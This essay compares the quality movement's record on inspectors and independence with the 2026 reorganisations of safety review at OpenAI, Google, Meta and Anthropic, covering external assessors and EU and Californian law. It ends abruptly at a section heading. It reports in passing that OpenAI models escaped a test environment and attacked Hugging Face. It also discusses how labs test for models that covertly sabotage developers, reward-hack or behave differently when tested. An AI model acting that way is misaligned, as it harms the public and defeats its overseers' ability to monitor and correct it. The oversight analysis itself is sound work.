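# When AI labs stop having separate safety inspectors: what the quality movement's record suggests

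## What inspectors do and why the quality movement wanted fewer of them

Quality control means making sure a product is sound before a customer gets it. For much of the twentieth century, factories left this to inspectors who worked in a separate unit from the people who made the product. The quality movement, which began in the 1920s and was strongest in the 1980s and 1990s, aimed to prevent defects during production instead of sorting them out afterwards, and its leaders wanted far less inspection. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI applied similar reasoning to safety when it merged its safety and research teams under one leader. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development, with an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models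 and launches. Whether that is wise depends on what separate inspectors did and whether anyone still does it without them.

### Four jobs in one post

An inspector finds defects, keeps defective items from leaving the building, records how many there were and, by being around, may make other people more careful. A firm that abolishes the post loses each of these unless it finds another way to do it.

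Even when testers do their job well, a firm can easily find a defect and release the product anyway. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, the American statistician W. Edwards Deming (1975) complained of managers who ignored test results, or who went ahead "test or no test, to beat a competitor to the market-place".

Inspectors also count defects, a role that is easier to overlook. Deming knew of a company that had "reduced" its defects by getting rid of eight inspectors out of ten. This worked, he wrote, until "the defectives start coming back with claims attached". He named no firm and gave no figures, so the story is only an anecdote, but the number of recorded defects does depend on how hard anyone looks as well as on how many there are. A company that cuts inspection will see its recorded defects fall even if the product is getting worse. It then learns about defects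 mainly from escapes, the ones that pass every check and reach the user. Judging whether removing inspectors did harm therefore requires a measure that did not come from the inspectors.

Defect counts can also be useless when a plant still has inspectors. *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971) describes a plant that recorded how many defective items each operator made in a month but not how many items each made in total, so nobody could calculate a defect rate.

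Deterrence has the least evidence behind it, though many managers believed in it. One factory had workers redo their rejects in their own time. Its managers told Deming this was a continual reminder that the firm would not tolerate bad work. A trucking company sent drivers the same warning letter for every mistake, whether it was their first of the year or their fifteenth. Deming went through a year of records for 150 drivers and found 617 mistakes. Seven drivers had made 18% of them, and those seven had been driving hard routes or unusually high mileages. He thought the letters did nothing except demoralise everyone else. But he did not compare mistakes with and without letters, so his case against deterrence was not based on a measurement of its effect.

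### From inspection departments to total quality management

The Hawthorne Works near Chicago, where Western Electric made telephone equipment for the Bell System, had an inspection department of more than 5,000 people, according to Assembly Magazine. They checked for quality at central stations at the end of the production lines. Joseph Juran, an engineer who joined the Bell System in 1924 and became one of the movement's main teachers, later wrote in Quality Digest about arrangements like this. When bad goods reached a client, senior managers would ask the chief inspector, "Why did you let this get out?" They less often asked the production manager, "Why did you make it this way?" In time people came to believe that quality was the inspection department's business. If Juran was right, a large inspection department could encourage careless work, since the people making the product could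 leave quality to somebody else.

The alternative came from the same company. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Western Electric and then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, devised the control chart in 1924. The chart plots measurements of samples over time, with upper and lower limits calculated from those measurements. A point outside the limits is a signal to look for a cause. In 1926 a team from the Laboratories proposed that Hawthorne try statistical methods. ASQ's *Joseph M. Juran* records that Juran was one of three people in the new department that took them up.

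For many years control charts "did not take at all" at Hawthorne, according to Managers-Net, because people there found the sampling inspection of Shewhart's colleagues Harold Dodge and Harry Romig more practical. An inspector checks a random sample from each batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch on the result. The first statistical reform to succeed therefore made inspection cheaper but kept it at the end of production.

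During the Second World War, thousands of American inspectors, foremen and engineers took government-sponsored classes in quality control. The ideas then spread to Japan, where Deming began giving eight-day courses to engineers in 1950. He also lectured to the heads of large companies. In *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan*, he recalled telling them that their engineers' knowledge would achieve little unless top managers took responsibility for their own part in quality. Juran taught there too. Kaoru Ishikawa, who led a Japanese committee on how to sample ore and other bulk materials, later promoted quality circles, small groups of workers who study and revise their own part of production. By 1975 Deming put their membership at three million.

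In the United States, Philip Crosby, head of quality at the conglomerate ITT, made "zero defects" the best-known slogan of the period. Deming called the phrase "a theatrical catchword" because it suggested that defects would go away if workers tried harder. He became famous there only after a 1980 NBC broadcast, *If Japan Can, Why Can't We?* He then advised Ford and General Motors, and in 1986 published *Out of the Crisis*. This work led to total quality management (TQM), the company-wide form of the movement, in which every employee is responsible for quality and for improving the process. TQM became popular with little research behind it. *A Study Regarding the Organizational Climate* (Polito, 2002) reviewed the writing on Deming's philosophy and found mostly success stories and restatements of the principles, with very little rigorous quantitative work.

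### A stable process

A stable process was supposed to make mass inspection unnecessary. Its results vary only within predictable limits, so a sample is a fair guide to the rest. In the 1971 lecture, Deming gave the example of twenty workers who had spent a week on essentially the same operation. Each had made about the same number of items, and 2% of all the items were defective.

Suppose each worker made 1,000 items (a number assumed for easy arithmetic). The average worker would have 20 defective ones. Luck alone would spread workers' counts around that average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. Control limits usually sit three standard deviations either side of the average, here at about 7 and 33. A worker with 12 defects and a worker with 28 may therefore be equally good. A worker with 45 almost certainly has a specific problem, perhaps a worn tool or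 a misunderstood instruction, and ought to look for it.

In Deming's example, all twenty workers fell inside the limits. Telling off the worker with the most defects would have been pointless, and a prize for the one with the fewest would have rewarded luck. The 2% came from the materials, machines and methods they all shared, which only management could change. Deming thought most trouble in industry came from shared causes like these. From his own experience, he estimated the proportion at 85% in 1975 and at 94% in *Out of the Crisis*.

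A firm with a stable process can predict next week's output from a modest number of checks, so it learns little more by inspecting every piece. This argument for fewer inspectors has two limits. First, a stable process can still turn out defective products. The twenty workers would have gone on producing 2% defective items indefinitely, and somebody would have received them. Second, stability takes work. Deming wrote that in manufacturing it is "an achievement", which people reach by removing specific causes of trouble one at a time. Until they have done so, last month's sample is a poor guide to this month's output. As far as Deming's account goes, the company that dismissed eight inspectors out of ten made the saving without doing this work.

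### What Deming's third point rules out

*Out of the Crisis* gives managers fourteen points. The third, as worded in IndustryWeek's *Lessons for Management* (1994), begins, "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." Managers should make inspection "on a mass basis" unnecessary by seeing that the product is made well from the start.

In another passage, which the Deming Institute reproduces, he called inspection to improve quality "too late, ineffective, costly". It is too late because the firm has already paid for the material and labour, and can only scrap or repair the item. Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection* records Deming's joke about this, "you burn the toast, I'll scrape". Inspection is costly because the firm pays people to make the defect, find it and fix it, and must keep paying them to do so until someone fixes the cause.

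The charge that inspection is ineffective is the weakest of the three. Inspectors miss defects and disagree with each other, but an inspector who misses one defect in five still stops the other four, and inspection can improve. In the 1971 lecture, Deming described a calculation that the workload giving a set level of reliability at the lowest cost was only 60 items per inspector per day. After changes to supervision and physical conditions, that figure tripled.

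Deming's third point objects to "dependence" on inspection and to "mass" inspection. He could not have wanted to end all inspection, because a control chart consists of inspection results. He wanted those results to reach the worker quickly, quality to be assured between one operation and the next, and someone to re-inspect small samples to see how good the inspectors were. In 1975 he listed inadequate testing of prototypes and incoming materials among the faults of management. Hunter reads him the same way in *Inspection is too late*, treating inspection as a bad filter but a useful source of data, both for noticing that a process has gone wrong and for judging whether a change has helped. Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, says that car makers and their suppliers made roughly this shift away from mass inspection in the 1980s, though even the best still test every engine before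 installing it and have people look over the paint.

In 1971 Deming said it was "irrelevant" to his principles whether workers inspected their own work. So his third point is an argument for a better process, whoever does the inspecting. On its own, it does not support self-inspection, meaning checks by the person or team that did the work.

Deming also allowed exceptions. He wrote in *Out of the Crisis* that some mistakes are "inevitable but intolerable", and his examples, as Baudin reports them, were integrated circuits and a bank's calculations and paperwork. Nobody knew how to make complicated chips so that every one worked, and Baudin wrote in 2012 that this was still true, so chipmakers sort the good chips from the bad at the end of production. They use automatic test equipment, which is more consistent than a human inspector but only as relevant as the tests people program into it.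 Baudin found the bank example odd now that people pay bills online, though he would still expect a person to check a $300,000 transfer from Russia. According to Curious Cat, Deming also accepted that checking every item may be necessary where safety is at stake.

These exceptions may cover more cases than the third point's fame suggests. Papadakis, an inspection specialist at a manufacturer, applied Deming's cost rule for choosing between full inspection and none to a set of factory cases, and in several of them full inspection stayed necessary indefinitely. A product falls into this class when nobody knows how to prevent a defect and letting it out is unacceptable. An AI lab that could not reliably train dangerous behaviour out of a model, and could not accept the consequences of releasing it, would be in the same position as the chipmaker, whom Deming advised to keep inspecting.

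### Five parts of independence

If some inspection has to stay, it matters whom the inspectors answer to. Sitting in a different unit makes an inspector separate, but it does not make the check independent. An independent check comes from someone who does not answer to the people responsible for the work or its schedule, who can see what they need to see, and who can report or stop what they find. In practice that comes down to five questions:

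1. Reporting line: does the checker's boss also answer for the output or the deadline? A boss who does will have a reason to want a pass.
2. Pay and career: who decides the checker's bonus and next promotion? A separate reporting line is worth less if the head of production has a say in both.
3. Access to information: can the checker see the product, the test data and the record of past failures without needing the goodwill of the people under review?
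4. Stop authority: does the checker have a recognised right to halt work or a release when a problem turns up, or only a right to advise?
5. Freedom to report outside: can the checker tell a regulator, a customer or the public, and still have a job afterwards?

A check can have some of these and lack others. An outside assessor may be independent of the company but see only what the company chooses to show. An engineer on the development team, who may have access to everything, may work for a manager who sets both the engineer's bonus and the launch date.

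Deming admired a more deliberate mixture of embedding and independence, which his colleague Morris Hansen had developed at the US Census Bureau. The bureau placed statisticians inside its subject divisions, such as housing, agriculture and business. Each answered to the head of the division on administrative matters and to a chief statistician on statistical ones, where the chief statistician's decision was final. Promotion depended on merit as a statistician, so nobody got ahead by defending what Deming called the "pet whims" of a division chief. The statisticians worked alongside the people whose methods they judged, which presumably gave them a good view of the work, but their careers did not depend on pleasing those people. Checkers can therefore be both embedded and independent, at least on paper. Deming did not compare the bureau with others organised differently, or discuss whether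 the statisticians could take a dispute outside. He also presented as a virtue what looks like a weakness. The division chief had "complete latitude" to accept or reject the statisticians who worked there, so a chief who found one inconvenient could presumably ask for another.

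## Who checks frontier AI models after the 2026 reorganisations

The Census Bureau's statisticians had two bosses, and the one who judged their statistics did not run the division they worked in. OpenAI's safety teams have reported since July 2026 to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. They therefore do embedded safety review, meaning review by staff who sit in, or report through, the organisation that develops the model.

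An organisation chart shows only part of how a lab checks its models. Staff test each frontier model (one of the most capable a company has) for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Somebody else then decides whether the results and safeguards are good enough to release it. That person may be free to ignore the testers, and outsiders may have no way of finding out.

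### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI had disbanded safety teams before. It set up Superalignment in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of its computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI, ended that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Mission Alignment lasted 16 months, until February 2026. The Next Web counted the July merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead.

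OpenAI's Superalignment team was mainly a research group, so closing it did not remove anyone whose job was to pass or fail a model. The company's nearest equivalent to an inspection department was its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024 and whose work included the tests for dangerous abilities, left at the time of the merger. Saachi Jain, who had previously led OpenAI safety teams, became interim head, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Mark Chen's argument for involving safety staff earlier resembles Deming's complaint that inspection comes too late. A lab that finds a dangerous tendency in a finished model has probably already planned the launch. The Next Web reported that critics replied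 that a safety team inside research has less independence and power to delay or block a product.

A lab could accept both Chen's argument about preventing problems and the critics' argument about what happens when prevention fails. It would place safety researchers with the people who train models and have someone else judge the finished model. The merger therefore matters less if somebody outside research can still refuse a release.

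Whether the Preparedness team still exists is in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story and on 18 August added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

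In both accounts, separate senior staff inside existing teams are responsible for biological and cyber risks. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, has moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The accounts differ mainly on whether the new arrangement still counts as a Preparedness team. The Next Web's original article complained that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. According to OpenAI, Jain has that overview, but Jain's teams are among those that report to Glaese.

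There is a reasonable case for splitting such a team up. A central risk office can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, and its staff may be far from the engineers who know the model best. The Next Web also pointed out that in early August, after the reported break-up, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability. Somebody could evidently still slow development, but OpenAI had not said who made that decision, so the slowdown is poor evidence that the reorganised safety staff could have forced one.

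By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. One resignation cannot show which checks were failing, but the person who writes up the safety results knows them better than almost anyone outside the company.

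### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advice from decisions and sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reviews whether the safeguards are adequate. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving a deployment, testing further or adding protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

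Interpreting the test results takes judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet European and Californian rules, describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company says it has sometimes erred on the side of caution by treating a model as over the threshold because it could not rule this out. But the more a decision depends on judgement, the more it matters who makes it and what they stand to lose from a delay.

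Of the five parts of independence, the advisory group does well on access to information and badly on stop authority. Its members are insiders who can presumably see the test data, but they work for leaders who can overrule them and presumably influence their promotions. In 2025 a company spokesperson said that the group's leadership rotated on one-year terms, to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation may keep chairs from growing stale, but it also means that each chair will need another job when the term ends, quite possibly at OpenAI.

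The board committee, by contrast, can stop a launch. OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in September 2024 and gave it authority to delay launches over safety concerns, as Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced terms that let the committee halt a release even where the company's own thresholds would permit it. However, under the 2024 arrangement, company leaders briefed the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. If those briefings are still its main source, the committee learns about a model largely from the executives responsible for launching it.

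These rules appear to have changed little in 2026, although OpenAI has said they will change. The May governance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment decisions. It gives the board of OpenAI Ireland an oversight role for EU purposes, and OpenAI promises to publish the reasons for any material change within 30 days. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks the framework's web page rather than the document, shows only formatting changes in September.

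In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributed the decision to the breach and to Astra's abilities. The old framework stayed in use in the meantime, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used it to classify Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working at the end of that month on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

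In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI added a required review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. But leadership still appears able to reject the advisory group's advice.

The May framework lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it, but this may already be out of date. Scandinaro has left that job, and OpenAI's August statement mentioned leaders for three areas of risk but no successor.

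### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google has moved some of the teams that check its AI models closer to model development and others further from it. In April 2024 it transferred its Responsible AI research teams into Google DeepMind, its main AI lab, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as Google's *Building for our AI future* put it. Chen gave almost the same reason two years later. In August 2026 Google began moving DeepMind's responsibility unit, about 90 people, into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users.

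According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and limit what they could see of the work on Gemini, Google's main model. OpenAI's critics worry that safety staff are too close to the developers, whereas Google's staff expected to see less of the developers' work without gaining any independence. Global affairs has no model to launch, but its job includes persuading governments, and a bad result on a weapons test could make that harder. It is therefore hard to see how separating the inspectors further from the developers makes them more independent.

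Meta went further towards self-inspection. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments, which check features for privacy problems and possible harm to users before release. Human assessors previously had to approve these features. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, along with a list of requirements. The team itself then confirms that it has met them. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle novel and complex ones. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

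These reviews covered features in apps such as Instagram, not frontier models, so the comparison with OpenAI is loose. But the product team answers the questionnaire, so a risk the team has not thought of may never reach the software or a human reviewer. Any form of self-inspection could have the same weakness.

Anthropic also leaves the decision to its own executives. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether safeguards are sufficient. Staff first write up the evidence, and the two executives seek comments on it from inside and outside the company. A February 2026 revision added regular public risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic's board has an unusual source of independence. A trust elects a majority of its members, and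 the trustees may not directly hold company stock, Fortune reported in October 2026.

Anthropic stands out for its use of second opinions. For a 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage their users or the company, it published reviews by a separate internal group, the Alignment Stress-Testing team, and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Outside review of Anthropic has also produced findings that a company might have preferred to avoid. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions that a METR report on how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models led some people in the field to call for regulation.

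### Outside assessors at OpenAI

External assessors are people or bodies outside a company that examine its models or safety practices. Labs have used them for years, but often late in the process. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their work as evaluations of frontier models that confirm OpenAI's safety claims or add evidence to them.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses some of the most severe risks, which arise while a company is using the model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo, which looks for signs that AI systems are covertly working against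 their developers, concluded that no test of a final model could have caught the Hugging Face incident. This is Chen's case for early involvement, applied to outside evaluators. Apollo supplies such assessments, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning does not depend on who carries out the work.

In September 2026 frontier AI companies promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the promise on 12 September, after a similar one from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed these commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. On 22 September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. According to Constantin's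 *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), the principles included giving the company time to fix problems before publication.

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company's descriptions and the assessors' own announcements show that their assignments differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | Scale and access |
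|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, saved versions from training, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own monitors may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; OpenAI also plans a second exercise on the monitors |
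| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model, to help monitor and debug training | Interpretability researchers, working mainly for an audience of OpenAI researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns the reward without doing the task properly. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings instead of only its answers.

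Goodfire fits the label "independent assessor" least well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought its role looked much like contract work, and noted a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. That work may well help prevent defects, but it gives the public less of a second opinion.

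Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms let its staff work on OpenAI's premises and read a model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They can ask for more access as they go, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides equipment.

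OpenAI must also approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is hard to avoid when outsiders handle a company's most sensitive systems. But it resembles the Census Bureau division chief's freedom to turn away a statistician, and a company could use it to keep out a critic. OpenAI's protocols for the programme also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, presumably to discourage people from moving straight from assessing the company to working for it.

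The assessors write their own conclusions, but OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo accepted a similar rule, on the condition that OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Both groups can explain publicly how redactions affected their work.

Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Readers would then know that evidence was missing, but perhaps not what it was about.

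Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because an unreleased model carried out the Hugging Face attack. A favourable public report could omit the model that most needed checking. But the full, unredacted findings go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly if talks with OpenAI's staff and executives fail. That could be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because it gives the people with stop authority a source of information outside the company's management. Transluce has no say over whether OpenAI releases a model.

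Critics judged the programme mainly against Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said employees help assessors find their blind spots. Employees may also be less willing to report something awkward once the company knows about the conversation.

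Tomek Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI now wanted to abandon it quietly. He was the company's technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI fired him and two other safety employees that autumn. Korbak may have a grievance, but the assessors' own announcements support the factual part of his criticism. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee.

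OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group, and that they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and thought the programme might satisfy separate commitments OpenAI had made under a White House accord, but did not think it met Altman's pledge.

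The access problem may also affect the results. By 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers said that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. METR's assignment is limited in a different way, because it covers only one training run. The search may find serious problems in that run, but a clean result would provide little evidence about the others.

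Even employee-level access would not produce a simple pass or fail. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of auditing AI companies was premature given the state of the science. Companies seldom make structured claims about risk that an outsider could prove wrong. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, whereas a factory inspector could check a part against a gauge. Apollo has tried to get round the problem by testing four specific claims on which OpenAI could be proved wrong, including the claim that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers.

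### What the law requires

European rules come closest to requiring independent testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their most powerful models for severe risks.

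The code lets a company skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few qualified evaluators exist worldwide, so the second exception could matter a good deal.

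OpenAI's governance framework, its public summary of how it follows the code, is softer on this point. The company writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which "may include independent third-party evaluators". A fuller internal version could contain a firmer commitment. The code also asks companies to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for checking that their risk processes are adequate. OpenAI's public framework states which OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in the United States and which in Europe, but not who does this checking.

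California mainly requires disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. Legislators considered compulsory independent audits in an earlier draft but dropped them.

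The Californian law gives more protection to people inside the companies. It bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing severe safety risks who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An embedded safety reviewer at OpenAI therefore has some legal protection when reporting to the authorities, whoever runs the department. The protection appears to cover only a developer's own employees. Embedded assessors work for other organisations, so what they can tell the public depends largely on their agreements with OpenAI.

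## What a second checker adds, in numbers

Outside assessors' value as checkers depends on how many problems they find that the company's own staff would have missed, not on how much they publish. The same is true of a second inspector in a factory. Simple arithmetic shows how much a second check can add, which can easily be very little.

### What gets past one check

Suppose a share p of items is defective and a checker has a detection rate of d. The share of all items that are defective and still reach the user is

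escapes = p(1 − d)

If 2% of 10,000 items are defective and an inspector finds 87% of defects, a figure from Boeing's attempt to remove inspections, the inspector catches 174 of the 200 defects and 26 escape. If the firm drops the check and nothing else changes, all 200 escape. To keep escapes at 26, the workers would have to cut defects by 87%.

The more defects an inspector caught, the more a firm must prevent once the inspector is gone. To let no more defects through than before, the firm must halve the number it produces if the inspector found half of them, and cut it by a factor of 20 if the inspector found 95%. Workers can help meet this target by starting to catch their own defects before passing items on.

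This calculation assumes a single check with no later tests. A later test that catches a fixed share of the defects that reach it would reduce escapes by the same proportion before and after the change, so the target would stay at 13%. The target is easier to meet if the later test is good at finding the defects the inspector used to find. The calculation also treats all defects as equally serious, although they usually differ in seriousness.

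### Two checkers

Let q be the share of defects that each of two checkers misses. If one checker's misses have nothing to do with the other's, they both miss q × q, or q². Usually their misses are related, and then

share that both miss = q² + r·q(1 − q)

Here r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both people miss exactly the same defects. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which for two such checkers is the probability that both miss a defect, minus q², all divided by q(1 − q). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a version for checkers with different error rates.

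With 1,000 defects and checkers who each miss 20%, the results are as follows.

| Who checks | Defects that escape |
|---|---|
| One checker | 200 |
| Two, with unrelated misses (r = 0) | 40 |
| Two, with r = 0.25 | 80 |
| Two, with r = 0.5 | 120 |
| Two, with identical misses (r = 1) | 200 |

At a correlation of 0.5, both checkers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12 of the defects, or 120 out of 1,000. The second checker finds 80% of all defects but only 40% of those the first checker missed (80 out of 200).

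A firm might therefore do better with a less skilled second checker whose misses are unrelated to the first checker's. If the second checker missed 40% of defects, the two would leave 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, or 80 escapes, compared with 120 when the second checker is the more accurate colleague. Even one who missed 60% would do as well as that colleague. For this reason, an outside assessor who knows a product less well than its developers could be useful, provided that the assessor notices different things.

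### Why people miss the same things

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking the majority result when the programs disagreed. They expected that separate teams would rarely make the same mistake. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

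Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases. If their failures had been unrelated, this would have happened in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once in two cases.

Some of the faults were slips, such as typing the wrong index in a list of coordinates, and others were misunderstandings. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same answer as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second program failed, the first did too.

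The students were writing programs, not inspecting them, but the lesson probably carries over to inspection. A reviewer who shared the mistaken belief about cosines would approve the faulty line, as would the person who wrote it. People who inspect their own work can catch slips, but if they caused a defect by misunderstanding something, the same misunderstanding is likely to keep them from noticing it.

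In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities, so they did not find that the faults came from attending the same one. They suspected that the faults arose because some parts of any problem are harder than others. Moving a checker to another department, or even another organisation, will not help much with mistakes that come from the problem's difficulty. Close colleagues have further reasons to share blind spots, because they read the same documents and discuss the same assumptions, but the experiment did not measure the size of this effect.

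About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. One possible explanation was that ordinary testing removes occasional individual slips and leaves the mistakes people have in common. If so, the defects that remain for a late check are unusually hard to detect, and it may catch a much smaller share of them than usual.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, but the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the shared mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were unrelated. The same geometrical mistake appeared in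 all three programming languages and with several companies' tools, although none of the tested programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

Redundancy still helped, but a second opinion protects much better against one person's incompetence than against a common misconception. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. Most of that gain came from outvoting the occasional very bad program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. At the 95th percentile, where the shared mistake dominated, voting only reduced failures from 429 to 419.

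### How accurate inspectors are

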